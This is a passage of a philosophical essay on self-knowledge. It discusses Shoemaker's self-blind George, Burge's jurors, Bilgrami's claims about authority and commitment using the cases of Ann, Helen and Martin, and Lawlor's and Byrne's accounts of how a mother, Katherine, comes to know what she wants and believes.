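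Shoemaker replies that George has left out the evidence that he has good reason to think it is raining. A neighbour with equally good reason would probably believe it too, and might just have mislaid her umbrella. Byrne and Paul answer that George must believe that the cat is wet to have this evidence. He cannot take into account that he has it unless he knows that he believes this, but he is supposed to be unable to detect his beliefs.

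George could learn what he believes by asking himself. He has already worked out that he should answer "Do you believe the cat is wet?" as he would answer "Is the cat wet?" But if he used this outward-looking method to learn his own beliefs, it would be hard to keep calling him self-blind. This helps Shoemaker, though only with beliefs that George thinks to ask himself about.

Even if George's behaviour were perfect, he might be faking self-knowledge. Byrne and Paul compare him to people with red-green colour blindness, who use other cues to tell red things from green ones so well that nobody discovered the condition until 1798. Their success does not show that other people lack colour vision, and likewise George's would not show that other people lack an inner sense. Perhaps other people have one and could fall back on George's methods if it failed.

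Barnett, in *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox*, argues that the paradox does not show that rationality requires people to know their beliefs. He says it does not support two weaker requirements either: that a person who believes something must believe that she does, and that she must not believe that she doesn't. There are many rival explanations of why Moore's sentence is absurd, and several are about assertion. For example, someone who says that it is raining implies that she believes it, and if she adds "but I don't believe it", she takes this back. George can see why he should not talk like that even if he doesn't know what he believes.

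Moore's paradox is even less help with motives. Course notes from MIT (2015) suggest similar sentences about other states, such as "I'll be there, but I don't intend to be there", which sounds wrong. But there is nothing wrong with "I'm reporting Ben, but not because I want to hurt him." Ann could say this sincerely even if it were false, and nothing about the sentence would alert her to the mistake.

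### Cooperation and aspirin

Shoemaker also argued that George would be bad at cooperating. People get help by telling others what they want and think. In a 1988 passage quoted by Winokur (2022), Shoemaker says that if someone knew his own mind no better than others did, it would usually be more efficient for them to work out what he wants and thinks than to wait for him to do so and tell them. Suppose George and a friend are carrying a piano upstairs. If George has to study his own movements to discover that he wants a rest, his friend may well notice first.

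Winokur reports that the philosopher Charles Siewert wonders whether rational animals could cooperate just by acting in ways that reveal their attitudes, without having any thoughts about those attitudes. George could also say "The next step is loose." His friend would then know what she needed to know about the step, and could infer what George believed about it. Much cooperation requires people to talk only about the things they are dealing with, such as the piano, and not about their own attitudes.

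Shoemaker's last reason is that George would be a stranger to himself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument, he might watch himself taking aspirin without realizing that he was in pain. This is very hard to imagine, and it may be the best reason to think that nobody could be self-blind about pain. It is less persuasive about attitudes, because people are often strangers to themselves in small ways. Perhaps no sane person could be a stranger to her whole mind, but Ann is a stranger to only one of her desires, and that is enough to cast doubt on the necessity claim.

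### Why a capacity needs no special source

Even if Shoemaker is right that a rational person must be able to know her own beliefs, it does not follow that she knows them in any particular way. In *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, Kind (2003) objects that Shoemaker conflates self-knowledge with introspective awareness, which is only one way of getting it. She argues that George can use the evidence available to outsiders, and that this is enough to account for what Shoemaker says about Moore's paradox.

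Gertler develops the point in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* using the views of David Armstrong, an Australian philosopher who believed in inner sense and described it as a self-scanning process in the brain. Armstrong agreed that purposeful thinking requires some awareness of one's own mind, so he can say that nobody counts as rational unless her scanner works. In the same way, nobody can be a lifeguard unless she can swim, but that requirement doesn't explain how lifeguards learned to swim. Baldwin answered Bilgrami similarly, by making the causal link a condition of responsible agency.

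On Shoemaker's theory of how rational people know their beliefs, if George is rational and has the concept of belief, then his believing that he believes it is raining is "nothing over and above" his believing that it is raining. No mechanism is needed to connect the two. In *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, Cox (2020) sees some merit in this theory but notes that most philosophers reject it.

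Daniel Stoljar, a critic of Shoemaker, agrees that George is impossible. He points out in *Rationality and Acquaintance in Theories of Introspection* that irrational people also have beliefs about what they believe, so being rational can hardly be part of having such a belief. He also thinks that Shoemaker understands rationality too narrowly to rule George out. If being rational is only a matter of avoiding contradictions, taking the means to one's ends and so on, George can do all of this and still form no beliefs about his own mind.

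### The two jurors

The American philosopher Tyler Burge argues that rational people can know their attitudes, and also that they have a right to rely on their judgements about them. His argument starts from critical reasoning, in which a person examines her own beliefs and reasons and corrects them where necessary. In a slightly simplified version of Gertler's reconstruction, it begins like this:

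1. Rational people are answerable to norms of reason, such as the norm that beliefs should fit the evidence.
2. To satisfy some of these norms, they must reason critically about their own attitudes.
3. They cannot do this unless they can know what those attitudes are.
4. If someone is obliged to do something, she can do it.
5. So rational people can know their own attitudes.

Burge then argues that the norms could not guide a person in changing her beliefs after reflecting on them unless she had a right to trust her judgements about what she believes. He calls this right an "entitlement". She can be entitled to a judgement without being able to explain what justifies it. It is enough that such judgements are reliable in normal circumstances and that she is permitted to make them. Burge thinks she is, because critical reasoning depends on them. For example, a juror need not prove that he believes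 the defendant is guilty before asking whether he ought to believe it.

Burge thinks that this knowledge cannot rest on observation alone. He imagines a juror who realises the evidence is weak but finds he still believes the defendant is guilty. Gertler replaces him with two jurors. One sees that the evidence is weak and immediately stops believing the defendant is guilty. The other has to repeatedly picture the defendant asleep in bed at the time of the crime until the belief fades. Burge would say that the second juror knows his belief only as an observer would, and that only the first is reasoning critically.

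Gertler replies that the jurors differ in how directly they can act on their reasons, but need not differ in how they know their beliefs. She compares the second juror to Sebastian Gallegos, a Marine corporal who lost an arm in Afghanistan. Before the injury, Gallegos could just bend his arm. To bend his prosthetic arm, he had to think about contracting a biceps he no longer had. The second juror has to manage his belief in a similarly roundabout way.

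This reply seems right. Suppose another juror tells the first, "You decided he was guilty before the trial started." She thinks back over the week, realises this is true, and immediately drops the belief. She learned of the belief from a colleague and from her own past behaviour, but she still reasoned well about it.

### Being able to know and knowing

We now have to separate three conclusions that someone might draw about a rational person:

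- **Capacity:** she can know what she believes and wants.
- **Entitlement:** she may rely on her judgements about what she believes and wants.
- **Actual knowledge:** she knows the beliefs and desires that led to each action for which she is responsible.

Someone who can read and has a library card is able and entitled to read every book on the shelves, but she may not have opened any of them.

The case against self-blindness supports at most a capacity for self-knowledge, and Burge's argument supports a capacity and an entitlement, but the necessity claim requires actual knowledge. Ann has the capacity and the entitlement but lacks some of the knowledge. She could discover her spite, and might do so if a friend asked the right question. She is also entitled to her true judgement that she wants to do her duty. But an entitlement to make judgements does not give her knowledge of a desire about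 which she has made none. Nor does it ensure that she is right about why she reported Ben, since normally reliable judgements are sometimes wrong.

Burge's fourth premise cannot establish that Ann knows her motives. If she ought to know them, it may follow that she can, but not that she does, just as people who ought to keep a promise sometimes break it.

The argument from norms may even count against Bilgrami. Norms apply to people who violate them as well as to people who obey them. If Ann should have examined her motives before she went to her employer, her failure to do so is a second fault, and people do not usually escape blame for one fault by pointing to another.

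Bilgrami does want more than a capacity or an entitlement, but he relies on his own arguments from commitment and resentment to get it. Either those arguments don't cover Ann's spite, or her spite puts them in doubt.

### A mouse in the rice

Burge's second premise is also questionable, because people can often correct their beliefs by thinking only about the world. *Expressivism, Self-Knowledge, and Critical Rationality* describes a woman who finds a hole in a bag of rice and what look like mouse droppings on the shelf, and concludes that there is a mouse in the house. On a view like Burge's, she is responsible for this belief because she can step back and consider whether her other beliefs justify it. The philosopher David Owens objects that such second-order judgements look like "an idle wheel". The hole and the droppings already give her a reason to believe there is a mouse, and it is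 hard to see what she adds by judging that they do.

Now suppose she looks more closely. The droppings turn out to be caraway seeds, and a nail sticks out of the shelf where the bag was. She stops believing there is a mouse. She had to think about seeds and nails to do this, but not about her beliefs.

The essay adds that the supervision would never end. If her belief about the mouse is reasonable only because a second-order judgement has approved it, that judgement seems to need approval from a third, and so on. If the second-order judgement can be reasonable without supervision, perhaps the belief about the mouse can be too. Stoljar agrees that people can avoid contradicting themselves without knowing what they believe. He compares the rules of rationality to the grammar rules of a first language, which people follow without being able to state them.

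This describes most everyday reasoning well, but not all of it. Suppose the first juror suspects that she believes a witness only because he reminds her of her son. To find out, she has to consider her own belief and where it came from, not just think harder about the crime. Burge claims only that critical reasoning must sometimes involve such a review and that the review must normally be available, so the threat of an endless series of supervisors does little to weaken his view.

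Self-knowledge is therefore useful mainly when something other than the evidence affects what a person thinks or does. Spite affected Ann in this way, though she did not need to know about it to see that she had reason to leave Ben alone.

### Alfie and Bettie

Roelofs argues in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge* that rational agents could manage without knowledge about "I" if they had enough knowledge about "we", a less radical claim than the title suggests. The example is Alfie and Bettie, a future couple whose brain implants connect them so closely that they think of themselves only as a pair. If Alfie's trousers catch fire, Bettie can decide that "we" should take them off, and Alfie's hands will do it without either of them needing to know which one is Alfie.

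Burge argued that a reasoner needs the concept "I" to mark the beliefs she can correct directly. She can correct a mistake in her own reasoning by changing her mind, but to correct one in George's she has to persuade him, and he may have evidence that she lacks. Roelofs replies that implants could remove both differences. Each partner would automatically have the gist of the other's evidence and could correct the other's beliefs without speaking. The partners could then use "ours" to mark the beliefs they can correct directly, just as well as everyone else uses "mine".

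This may well be possible, but it is not a counterexample to Bilgrami. Alfie and Bettie know what they believe and why they act. Alfie may not know whether he or Bettie decided to take off the trousers, but he can still say that the reason was the fire. Ann, by contrast, knows that she reported Ben but is wrong about why. Roelofs does not go as far as Derek Parfit, who defended the possibility of rational agents who have no first-person concepts and think only of streams of experiences and actions.

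### How rational a person has to be

The philosophers Hilary Kornblith and Quassim Cassam doubt that human beings meet a standard of rationality high enough to guarantee self-knowledge. Suppose rationality required people to know all their beliefs. Someone who believed that it was raining would have to know that she believed it. Knowing this involves a further belief, which she would also have to know about, and so on forever.

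Barnett thinks this objection is too quick. Many philosophers are tempted to say that a rational person believes everything that follows from her beliefs, which would also require infinitely many beliefs. They tend to respond to this problem by restricting the requirement or treating it as an ideal, and defenders of self-knowledge can do the same.

But an ideal of rationality does not support the necessity claim, because people can be responsible for what they do without being ideally rational. Bilgrami would need a standard high enough to guarantee that people know their motives, yet low enough for the staff of an accounts department to meet. Ann reasons about as well as her colleagues, so a standard that excludes her because of one unnoticed desire will eventually exclude most of them too.

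It can even be rational to be wrong about oneself. Kate trusted her therapist when he told her that she distrusted her mother, and he may have been right about many things before that. Barnett mentions a similar case, in which one psychologist after another tells someone that he does not really believe that his mother loves him. If they are distinguished enough, perhaps he should at least wonder whether they are right.

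Stoljar tries to defend the link between rationality and self-knowledge without setting the standard so high. His "introspection principle" is that if someone is in a conscious state, she should believe that she is in it. This holds only if other things are equal, it matters to her whether she is in the state, she is able to form the belief, and she doesn't have overwhelming evidence against it. A rational person who consciously sees a fox will typically believe that she sees one. But if she sees a thousand-sided figure, she need not believe that she does, because she cannot tell it from one with a thousand and one sides.

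These qualifications deal with much of the worry. Hardly anyone cares whether she believes that she believes that she believes it is raining, so the endless series never starts. Kate has an excuse if her therapist's word was strong enough evidence. And ordinary people can follow the principle without having heard of it, just as they follow rules of grammar they have never heard of.

The principle also explains what is wrong with George, who breaks a rule of rationality whenever he has a conscious belief and fails to notice it. Adding a rule that George breaks may seem too easy a way to show that he is irrational. He follows the evidence, avoids contradictions and acts sensibly, so one might think he has a handicap but is still rational. According to a summary by the philosophy podcast Friction, in *152. Daniel Stoljar*, Stoljar's main argument in *The Introspection Principle* (2026) is that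 the principle solves many puzzles about introspection at once, whereas each rival theory was designed to solve one. That is a respectable reason to accept a theory, but it would be more convincing if we had an independent reason to think George irrational.

But even if Stoljar is right, his principle requires very little of Ann. It applies only to conscious states, and her wish to see Ben humbled is not conscious. The franker Ann, who admits that she would enjoy Ben's downfall, does have a conscious desire. The principle requires her to believe that she has it, which she does, but not to know that it is why she went to her employer.

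## A woman who says she believes she is healthy but acts as if she were ill

Ann overlooked a desire she had. Someone might also make the opposite mistake and sincerely believe that she has a belief or desire that she lacks. Kate seemed to do this when her therapist persuaded her that she distrusted her mother. If such mistakes happen, then authority, the thesis that people have the beliefs and desires they think they have, is false.

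Bilgrami argues that they never happen with beliefs and desires of one important kind. His example is a woman who believes that she believes her health is fine, though she seems very anxious about it to everyone around her. Let's call her Helen and add some details. She takes her pulse in the lift. She has seen three doctors since Easter about the same cough, and she has twice cancelled a walking holiday with her friend Joan, saying that work was busy. When Joan asks whether she thinks she is ill, Helen sincerely answers, "No, I believe I'm perfectly well."

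### One belief or two

In Bilgrami's view, Helen believes that she is well, just as she says. She also believes that she is ill, or might be, but doesn't know that she believes this. Perhaps the thought upsets her, or perhaps she is too busy to be bothered with it. Bilgrami grants that it would be simpler to say she is wrong about believing she is well and really believes she is ill, but he thinks this is false. Self-intimation then fails for her belief about being ill, but she is right that she believes she is well.

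This reading may seem uncharitable because it gives Helen contradictory beliefs, and many philosophers accept a principle of charity that forbids attributing blatant contradictions to people. Bilgrami replies that doing so is uncharitable only if nothing explains the contradiction. Helen can't notice that two of her beliefs clash if she knows about only one of them. In other cases, a person knows about both beliefs but never compares them.

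It is less clear that Helen has the second belief at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), self-deceived people at least seem to hold on to a false belief despite the evidence, because of some motive or emotion, and they may act as if they were partly aware of the truth. Helen fits this description poorly, since her belief that she is healthy may be true. The entry adds that philosophers disagree about whether self-deception involves belief or some other attitude. Perhaps Helen is just frightened. A nervous passenger can grip the armrests while believing that the plane is safe, and we needn't suppose that he also believes it is about to crash. If Helen is like him, she knows what she believes, and both readings are wrong.

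To make her case a real test of authority, we have to add behaviour that fear explains less well. Suppose she calmly turns down a bargain five-year theatre subscription and gives her skis to a niece. She is now planning like someone who does not expect to be well, and the simple reading looks plausible again.

### Commitments and dispositions

Bilgrami's defence of his own reading depends on an ambiguity in the words "belief" and "desire". A desire to smoke may be an urge, which Bilgrami calls a disposition, or a commitment, which is something the smoker thinks he ought to act on. Bilgrami says that a smoker who has both has two different things. Beliefs can be commitments too. If Nigel believes that there is a table in front of him, he ought to believe that there is something in front of him and that he will hurt himself if he runs into it. His belief commits him to these further beliefs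 even if he never thinks of them.

A person can still have a commitment after failures to act that would rule out a disposition. If a man never reached for a cigarette, even with an open packet beside him and nothing to stop him, we would doubt that he had the urge to smoke. But a father who has resolved to be patient with his children may lose his temper most evenings and still be committed to patience. He remains committed as long as he accepts criticism for his failures and tries to do better, perhaps by training himself to leave the room.

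Bilgrami therefore takes Helen's behaviour as evidence of her dispositions. It shows that she has not lived up to her belief that she is well, but not that she lacks the belief. Suppose Joan mentioned the doctors and the skis, and Helen replied, "You're right, that's ridiculous, I must stop." Her reply would show that she has the commitment. According to Bilgrami, she has it even before the conversation, as long as she is ready to respond this way.

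The two readings now look closer. Someone who prefers the simple one can agree that Helen tends to act as if she were ill and that she would take Joan's criticism to heart. The remaining dispute is whether someone with these dispositions believes that she is well.

Bilgrami argues that beliefs cannot just be dispositions. Helen could sensibly ask herself, "I tend to act as if I were ill, but ought I to?" If beliefs were dispositions by definition, he thinks, this question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. He adapts this argument from one that G. E. Moore used about goodness.

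His opponent may answer that she is reporting a discovery, not offering a definition: beliefs turned out to be dispositions, just as water turned out to be H2O. Bilgrami replies with an argument from the logician Gottlob Frege. Eric, who knows no chemistry, could deny that water is H2O without being irrational, so the word "water" must have a sense, a way of presenting the liquid, as well as referring to it. The word "belief" must have a sense too. If this sense involves what a person ought to do, the opponent has failed to get rid of the "ought". If it involves only tendencies, she has offered a definition after all, and Moore's question applies again.

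Baldwin agrees with Bilgrami that beliefs are commitments, but disagrees with this argument. He objects that people can think about a natural property without thinking of it in the terms of natural science, so the way they think about it doesn't settle what it is. Bilgrami replies that if we cannot do without a concept, we should accept that a property corresponds to it.

Even if Bilgrami is right about this, he has shown only that tendencies are not enough for belief, which leaves open whether a commitment is enough without them. One might hold that a person believes she is well only if she accepts that she ought to live accordingly and mostly does so. The arguments from Moore and Frege don't count against this view, and it implies that Helen does not quite believe that she is well.

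### The argument from sincerity

Bilgrami's other argument is meant to show that Helen must have the belief she reports. It goes like this:

1. When Helen says that she believes she is well, she expresses a second-order belief only if she is sincere.
2. She is sincere only if she is ready to accept criticism for not living up to the belief, and to try to do better, should she discover that she has failed.
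3. This readiness is also what having the belief, as a commitment, consists in.
4. So if Helen is sincere, she has the belief she reports, and her second-order belief is true.

If Helen is insincere, she is not a counterexample to authority, because authority concerns what people believe about themselves, not what they pretend to believe. So she either is right about what she believes or has no second-order belief that could be wrong.

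The second premise is the doubtful one. Bilgrami defends it by asking what else could establish that Helen is sincere, given how she behaves. But she may have no reason to mislead Joan, may have written the same thing in her diary, and may look astonished when Joan laughs. We ordinarily call a speaker sincere if she says what she thinks is true, and all of this would be evidence that Helen does, however she would respond to criticism.

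Kate is sincere when she tells her friends that she distrusts her mother. If they caught her telling her mother a secret, she would probably start doubting her therapist. She would not feel that she had let herself down or resolve to be more guarded. Bilgrami can reply that Kate is talking about a disposition, and he never claimed authority for beliefs about dispositions. This is fair, but people seem to make mistakes about their commitments too.

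Martin says he believes that the housework is as much his job as his wife's, and that he would want her to tell him if he fell short. She tells him most evenings. He gets cross, complains about the traffic and leaves the dishes where they are. Martin sincerely thinks of himself as holding this belief, and is rather proud of it, but he is not ready to accept criticism or to do better. Bilgrami therefore has to say that Martin does not even believe that he has the belief, though it seems more natural to say that Martin is wrong about himself.

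Bilgrami's own account suggests how Martin could be wrong about the way he takes criticism. Readiness to accept criticism looks like a disposition, and Bilgrami allows in a note that trying to do better may involve a "second order" disposition. Bilgrami does not claim that people have authority about their dispositions, so he has no reason to deny that Martin can misjudge his own.

Bilgrami could define sincerity so that it includes this readiness. Martin would then be insincere without being dishonest, and authority would have no exceptions. But Joan could no longer conclude that Helen was sincere from the fact that Helen meant what she said, and would have to criticise her and see how she responded.

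The philosopher Annalisa Coliva defends authority in a similar way. In *First-Personal Self-Knowledge*, on The Brains Blog, she describes self-deception as a conflict between attitudes for which people are rationally responsible and attitudes that are merely dispositions. She concludes that self-deception is not a counterexample to authority. But Coliva (2009) says in *Self-knowledge and commitments* that her account explains self-knowledge of only "a limited class of mental states".

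Bagnoli argues instead, in *Self-Deception and Agential Authority*, that self-deception protects a person's sense of self by undermining her authority over her mental life. This conflicts with Bilgrami's view less than it seems to, because Bagnoli is concerned with how far people govern themselves, while authority in Bilgrami's sense only requires them to be right about what they believe. Helen could be right that she has a commitment and still be bad at acting on it.

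### The cancelled holidays

Suppose work was never very busy, and Helen really cancelled the holidays because she believed she was ill. Bilgrami's defence of authority implies that she did not know she had this belief. He allows self-intimation to fail here because he thinks the belief falls outside responsible agency. So, on his view, Joan would not be justified in resenting Helen for acting on it.

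Yet Bilgrami also says that Helen has her commitment because she would accept criticism for failing to live up to it, once she noticed the failure. The two cancelled holidays are among her failures. It is odd that Helen would be ready to accept criticism for something that nobody is entitled to resent.

Bilgrami might reply that criticism is milder than resentment and is about the future, so Joan could say "You must stop doing this" but not "How could you?" This distinction is possible, but it does not fit easily with his definition of self-intimation, which covers reactive attitudes towards people's conclusions as well as their actions. Few people resent a bad inference, so he seems to count some fairly mild criticism as a reactive attitude.

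When Helen realises why she cancelled, she might not only promise to stop but also apologise to Joan for two spoiled summers. She would then be taking responsibility for what she did when she did not know her reason. If the apology is appropriate, the necessity claim is false.

### Wanting a cigarette

Baldwin doubts that Bilgrami's account works for desires. He uses a version of Moore's paradox to show that beliefs and intentions are commitments. It is incoherent to think "I believe that it's raining, but it isn't" or "I intend to go to New York, but I'm not going to", because one takes on a commitment and immediately rejects it. But it is coherent to think "I want to have another cigarette, but I'm not going to". Someone who is giving up smoking may think this often, because he admits that he has the desire but does not treat it as a reason to smoke. Baldwin concludes that desires are commitments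 only if people endorse them.

Bilgrami replies that he had already said so. He explains in his book that "desire" can mean either a disposition or a commitment, and he discusses how people come to endorse their dispositions. He is right that the smoker is not a counterexample, because the smoker has an urge to smoke that he does not endorse, and Bilgrami never claimed authority for beliefs about urges.

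But his argument then does not explain why people trust reports of cravings. Hardly anyone will question a man who says he is dying for a cigarette, but his wife may well doubt him if he says he is determined to give up. People often trust reports of urges more readily than reports of commitments, so commitment cannot fully explain the authority they ordinarily give one another's reports.

### Commitments people do not acknowledge

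Calvin Normore, who commented on Bilgrami's book alongside Baldwin, thinks people can have commitments without knowing it. Normore says he seems to have commitments to his family and others that he never undertook, as well as commitments that he undertook but does not acknowledge. His beliefs also commit him to what follows from them, though he does not fully understand what that is. These examples threaten Bilgrami's short argument that people must know their commitments because they cannot try to live up to ones they do not know they have.

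Bilgrami agrees with much of this but uses the word "commitment" more narrowly. Helen's belief that she is well may commit her, in the broader sense, to believing that she does not need a fourth doctor. Bilgrami does not count this further belief as one of her commitments until she acknowledges it, because he thinks it would be wrong to direct reactive attitudes at people indiscriminately for everything their beliefs commit them to in the broader sense.

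This is sensible about logic, since a schoolboy who accepts the axioms of geometry is not to blame for failing to believe every theorem. It is less convincing about family obligations. Suppose Martin promised his father that he would look after his younger brother, but has since persuaded himself that he was only being polite. His brother, who has not heard from him for a year, is unlikely to agree that Martin has no commitment until he acknowledges one. People are not answerable for all their commitments, but it does not follow that they are answerable only for the ones they acknowledge.

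Bilgrami uses "commitment" narrowly, only for what a person has acknowledged, so it is also unsurprising that people know their commitments. This supports Gertler's complaint that Bilgrami's account applies most naturally to attitudes people are conscious of and endorse.

### Oblomov

Bilgrami ties belief so closely to commitment partly because he thinks that only agents can have beliefs and desires in the full sense. He argues for this with an exaggerated version of Oblomov, the idle hero of Goncharov's Russian novel *Oblomov*, which opens with him lying in bed.

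Goncharov's Oblomov clearly has desires, such as the desire not to put on his boots. Bilgrami instead imagines a man who has no practical point of view and thinks about everything, including himself, as a spectator would. He can predict that he will stay in bed, but he never decides to. He might notice that he desires some soup, but he never thinks of soup as desirable, or as something he has reason to get. As Bar-On reports, Bilgrami thinks such a man is merely "assailed" by states that resemble beliefs and desires. He has no commitments, because he does not stand by any of these states or try to live up to them.

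Normore doubts that people have two separate points of view, one as agents and one as spectators. He imagines a woman planning to bring him meals because he is eating too little. To decide what to do, she has to think about calories and driving times, which are facts a spectator could know. Bilgrami replies that people can use such facts but have to switch to the agent's point of view to see them as reasons to act. But he grants that a scientist who studies the world in a detached way is still an agent.

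This makes the exaggerated Oblomov hard to imagine. If he looks at the clouds and concludes that it will rain, he is weighing evidence, and he can do this badly and correct himself. He then seems to have a commitment, even though he stays in bed. If he never weighs evidence or draws conclusions, it is unsurprising that he has no beliefs in Bilgrami's sense. The example may well show that such beliefs require some mental activity, but not that they require the kind of agency for which people resent one another.

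It also does not show that every desire requires agency. Bar-On points out that Bilgrami's account does not cover desires that people may share with animals and young children, such as simply wanting a piece of fruit. A toddler can want a banana without being ready to accept criticism for not pursuing it.

### What Joan can learn from Helen's report

Joan does not need a theory of belief to decide whether to book a third walking holiday. She should give more weight to the last two holidays than to Helen's statement that she believes she is well. That statement is weak evidence of what Helen will do, because on either reading she could sincerely make it in May and cancel in July.

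Helen's statement that she is well is better evidence of what she stands by. It lets Joan ask her why she gave away her skis, and expect her either to admit that it was a mistake or to reconsider whether she really thinks she is well. If Helen had said she thought she was seriously ill, giving away the skis would have made sense, and Joan would have had to start with the medical evidence.

Martin's wife would warn Joan not to rely on this too much. People can be wrong about what they stand by, and Joan will learn more from how Helen responds to criticism than from what she first said. If Helen laughs at herself, buys the train tickets and sets off nervously in August, she probably meant to live as a healthy person all along. If she agrees with everything Joan says and then cancels every summer, Joan should eventually doubt that Helen stands by what she said.

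## A mother asks herself whether she wants another child: why her answer carries weight

Helen answered Joan's question about her health without hesitation, but some questions about one's own mind take longer. In *Knowing What One Wants*, Lawlor (2009) describes Katherine, a young mother who is watching her son sleep in his crib when the words "have another" come into her head. They startle her. She has been thinking about a second child on and off, but she can't tell whether the words are an order, a question, or the answer to a question she hadn't noticed asking.

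Katherine could ask herself whether to have another child, and the answer would depend on money, her health and what her husband thinks. She could also ask whether she wants one. Lawlor thinks these are different questions, though they are easy to confuse. Katherine might want a second child and decide against it, or try for one without really wanting it.

Suppose a few months later she tells her husband, Simon, "I want another child." He would ordinarily believe her. In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, McGeer describes this as a default. If a person is sane, sincere and not badly distracted, others presume that what she says about her own mind is true, and anyone who rejects it owes some explanation of how she came to be wrong. She has authority in the ordinary sense, though she can still be mistaken.

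In *Knowing What I Want*, the philosopher Alex Byrne thinks that people earn authority about their own desires through what they do afterwards, and that good manners have little to do with it. A man in an office who says he wants a cup of tea earns this authority by drinking the tea and looking pleased. Katherine has earned the same authority about tea, but she has no record of being right about whether she wants a second child. Byrne allows that people would more readily question a man who said he wanted to run the company or stay single for ever. Whether Simon should believe Katherine therefore depends partly on how she found out what she wants.

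### Detecting a desire

Perhaps Katherine has the inner scanner that David Armstrong believed in, and it registers her desire for another child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she can know what she wants without knowing anything about the scanner, as long as it is reliable. Simon should believe her because her scanner monitors her mind and his does not. For Armstrong, this is only a fact about how humans are wired, and a scanner in Simon's head could in principle monitor Katherine's mind. He would then know what she wanted as directly as she did. Katherine could be wrong about what she wants if her scanner malfunctioned.

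One difficulty is that a desire does not seem to be something a scanner could detect. Wanting lemonade is partly a tendency to go to the fridge if one thinks it contains lemonade, and to feel happy at the prospect of drinking some. It is hard to see how anything could detect such a tendency by inspecting a person's mind at one moment. But people can recognise something without checking everything that makes it what it is. Katherine, for example, can recognise her aunt across a street without looking at birth certificates.

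Katherine's months of uncertainty are a bigger problem for Armstrong's view. If she had a desire and a working scanner, she should have known the answer at the crib. Armstrong's defenders could say that the scanner detects only simple desires, such as thirst, or that she did not yet have a desire to detect. Either reply may be true, but neither explains how she gets from two puzzling words to an answer.

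### Working it out from the evidence

On Lawlor's account, Katherine works out whether she wants another child, and much of her evidence comes from her own thoughts and feelings. As she puts away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. When an acquaintance announces that she is pregnant, Katherine feels something that might be envy. She tries saying "I want another child" to herself, to see whether she can settle on it. If she can't, she goes back to imagining, this time on purpose. She pictures the crying and the night feeds, and notices that she likes picturing them. In the end she infers that she wants another child, because this best explains why she keeps coming back to the subject.

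Lawlor calls this "causal self-interpretation". Katherine is asking what causes these thoughts, much as she might ask what is causing a smell in the kitchen, rather than what it would be reasonable for a woman in her position to want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some support from psychology. Wilson and Dunn, describing a study by Schultheiss and Brunstein, report that people can detect unconscious motives if they picture a future event in detail and notice their emotional response to it.

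Katherine may misread the evidence. If she notices that the child she imagines is always exactly like the one she has, she may want to have her son as a baby again, which no second child could give her. Lawlor describes two signs that she has got it right. The desire makes sense of her imaginings, and once she accepts that she has it, they change. She stops asking "Do I want this?" and starts asking "How might we manage it?" Neither sign is proof, because some people dislike not knowing what they want so much that they cling to the first answer they think of and try to live up to it.

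On this account, Simon should defer to Katherine because she has more evidence than he does. He has seen her keep the baby clothes, but he did not experience her imaginings. She has privileged access to her own mind in the sense that she can learn about it in a way that outsiders with the same external evidence cannot. But her advantage shrinks as she tells him more. If she described every daydream and every twinge of envy, he or her sister might interpret them better than she did.

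Peter Carruthers would go further. He thinks people understand their own minds with the same faculty that evolved for understanding other people's. It works on what they see, hear and feel, including the words they hear in their heads. Quassim Cassam also holds that people know their desires by interpreting themselves, and he adds that knowing even a simple sensation, such as a pain, can take effort. Lawlor is more cautious, and grants that someone with flu seems simply to know that she wants to feel better.

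One might object that Katherine had no desire for a second child until she settled the question. Lawlor replies that Katherine feels she either really does or really doesn't want one, and would like to find out which. This feeling is some evidence against the objection, but not much, because parents choosing a baby's name can also feel that there is a right one to find.

If Lawlor is right, however, self-intimation can fail even for unrepressed desires. Suppose that, before the night at the crib, Katherine refused to lend her sister the old pram. She said it had a loose wheel and believed this was her reason, but she was really keeping it for a second child. Her sister, who had to buy a new one, could fairly be annoyed with her. If so, Katherine was responsible for refusing even though she did not know she wanted another child.

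### Looking at the world instead

People seem able to know most of their beliefs without a scanner or detective work. If Simon asks Katherine whether she thinks the nursery school is closed on Monday, she will think about Monday, not about herself. Byrne turns this outward-looking method into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p, where "p" stands for any statement. So Katherine can infer "I believe that the school is closed on Monday" from "The school is closed on Monday."

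This looks like a terrible inference, because plenty of things are true without Katherine believing them. The Philadelphia Phillies were originally known as the Quakers, but it would be silly to conclude from this that Simon believes it. When Katherine applies the rule to herself, however, it cannot mislead her:

1. She can infer something from p only if she believes p.
2. If she follows the rule, what she infers is that she believes p.
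3. So whatever she infers by the rule is true.

It is true even if p is false. Suppose Katherine looked at last year's calendar, and the school is open on Monday. She is wrong about the school but right about what she believes. A rule such as "If the clouds are dark grey, believe that it will rain soon" offers no such guarantee, even to people who are right about the clouds. (The one exception Byrne mentions is that someone might stop believing p in the moment it takes her to draw the conclusion.)

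Simon now has an excellent reason to defer to Katherine about her beliefs, since the rule works for her and he has no equivalent. The rule also secures something like authority in Bilgrami's sense, but only for second-order beliefs that people reach by following it. This excludes Kate's, which she reached by listening to a therapist.

The rule does not guarantee self-intimation. Byrne describes a woman, Pam, who cannot recall her new officemate's name. On the train home she remembers that it is Andy, so she presumably believed this all along. But in the office she could not start from "His name is Andy", because she couldn't recall his name.

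Critics have doubted whether the rule gives people knowledge. Matthew Boyle objects that the inference won't seem reasonable to the person making it, because the fact that a school is closed is no evidence about what she thinks. Byrne accepts that a true belief is not always knowledge, but thinks the critics must show what is missing. Nishi Shah and David Velleman point out that considering a question may give someone a new belief instead of revealing one she already had. This is a fair point if Simon wants to know what Katherine thought yesterday, but if he only wants to know what she thinks now, it doesn't matter whether the belief is new.

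It is much less clear that the method works for desires, though Byrne thinks it should. If people used one method for their beliefs and another for everything else, we would expect to find someone who had lost one and kept the other. She might know all her beliefs but discover that she had an itch only by catching herself scratching. Nobody like this seems to exist. Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich and David Finkelstein reply that Katherine has no suitable question about the world to ask. She can answer "Do I believe that the school is closed?" by asking "Is the school closed?", but no question about the world seems able to replace "Do I want another child?"

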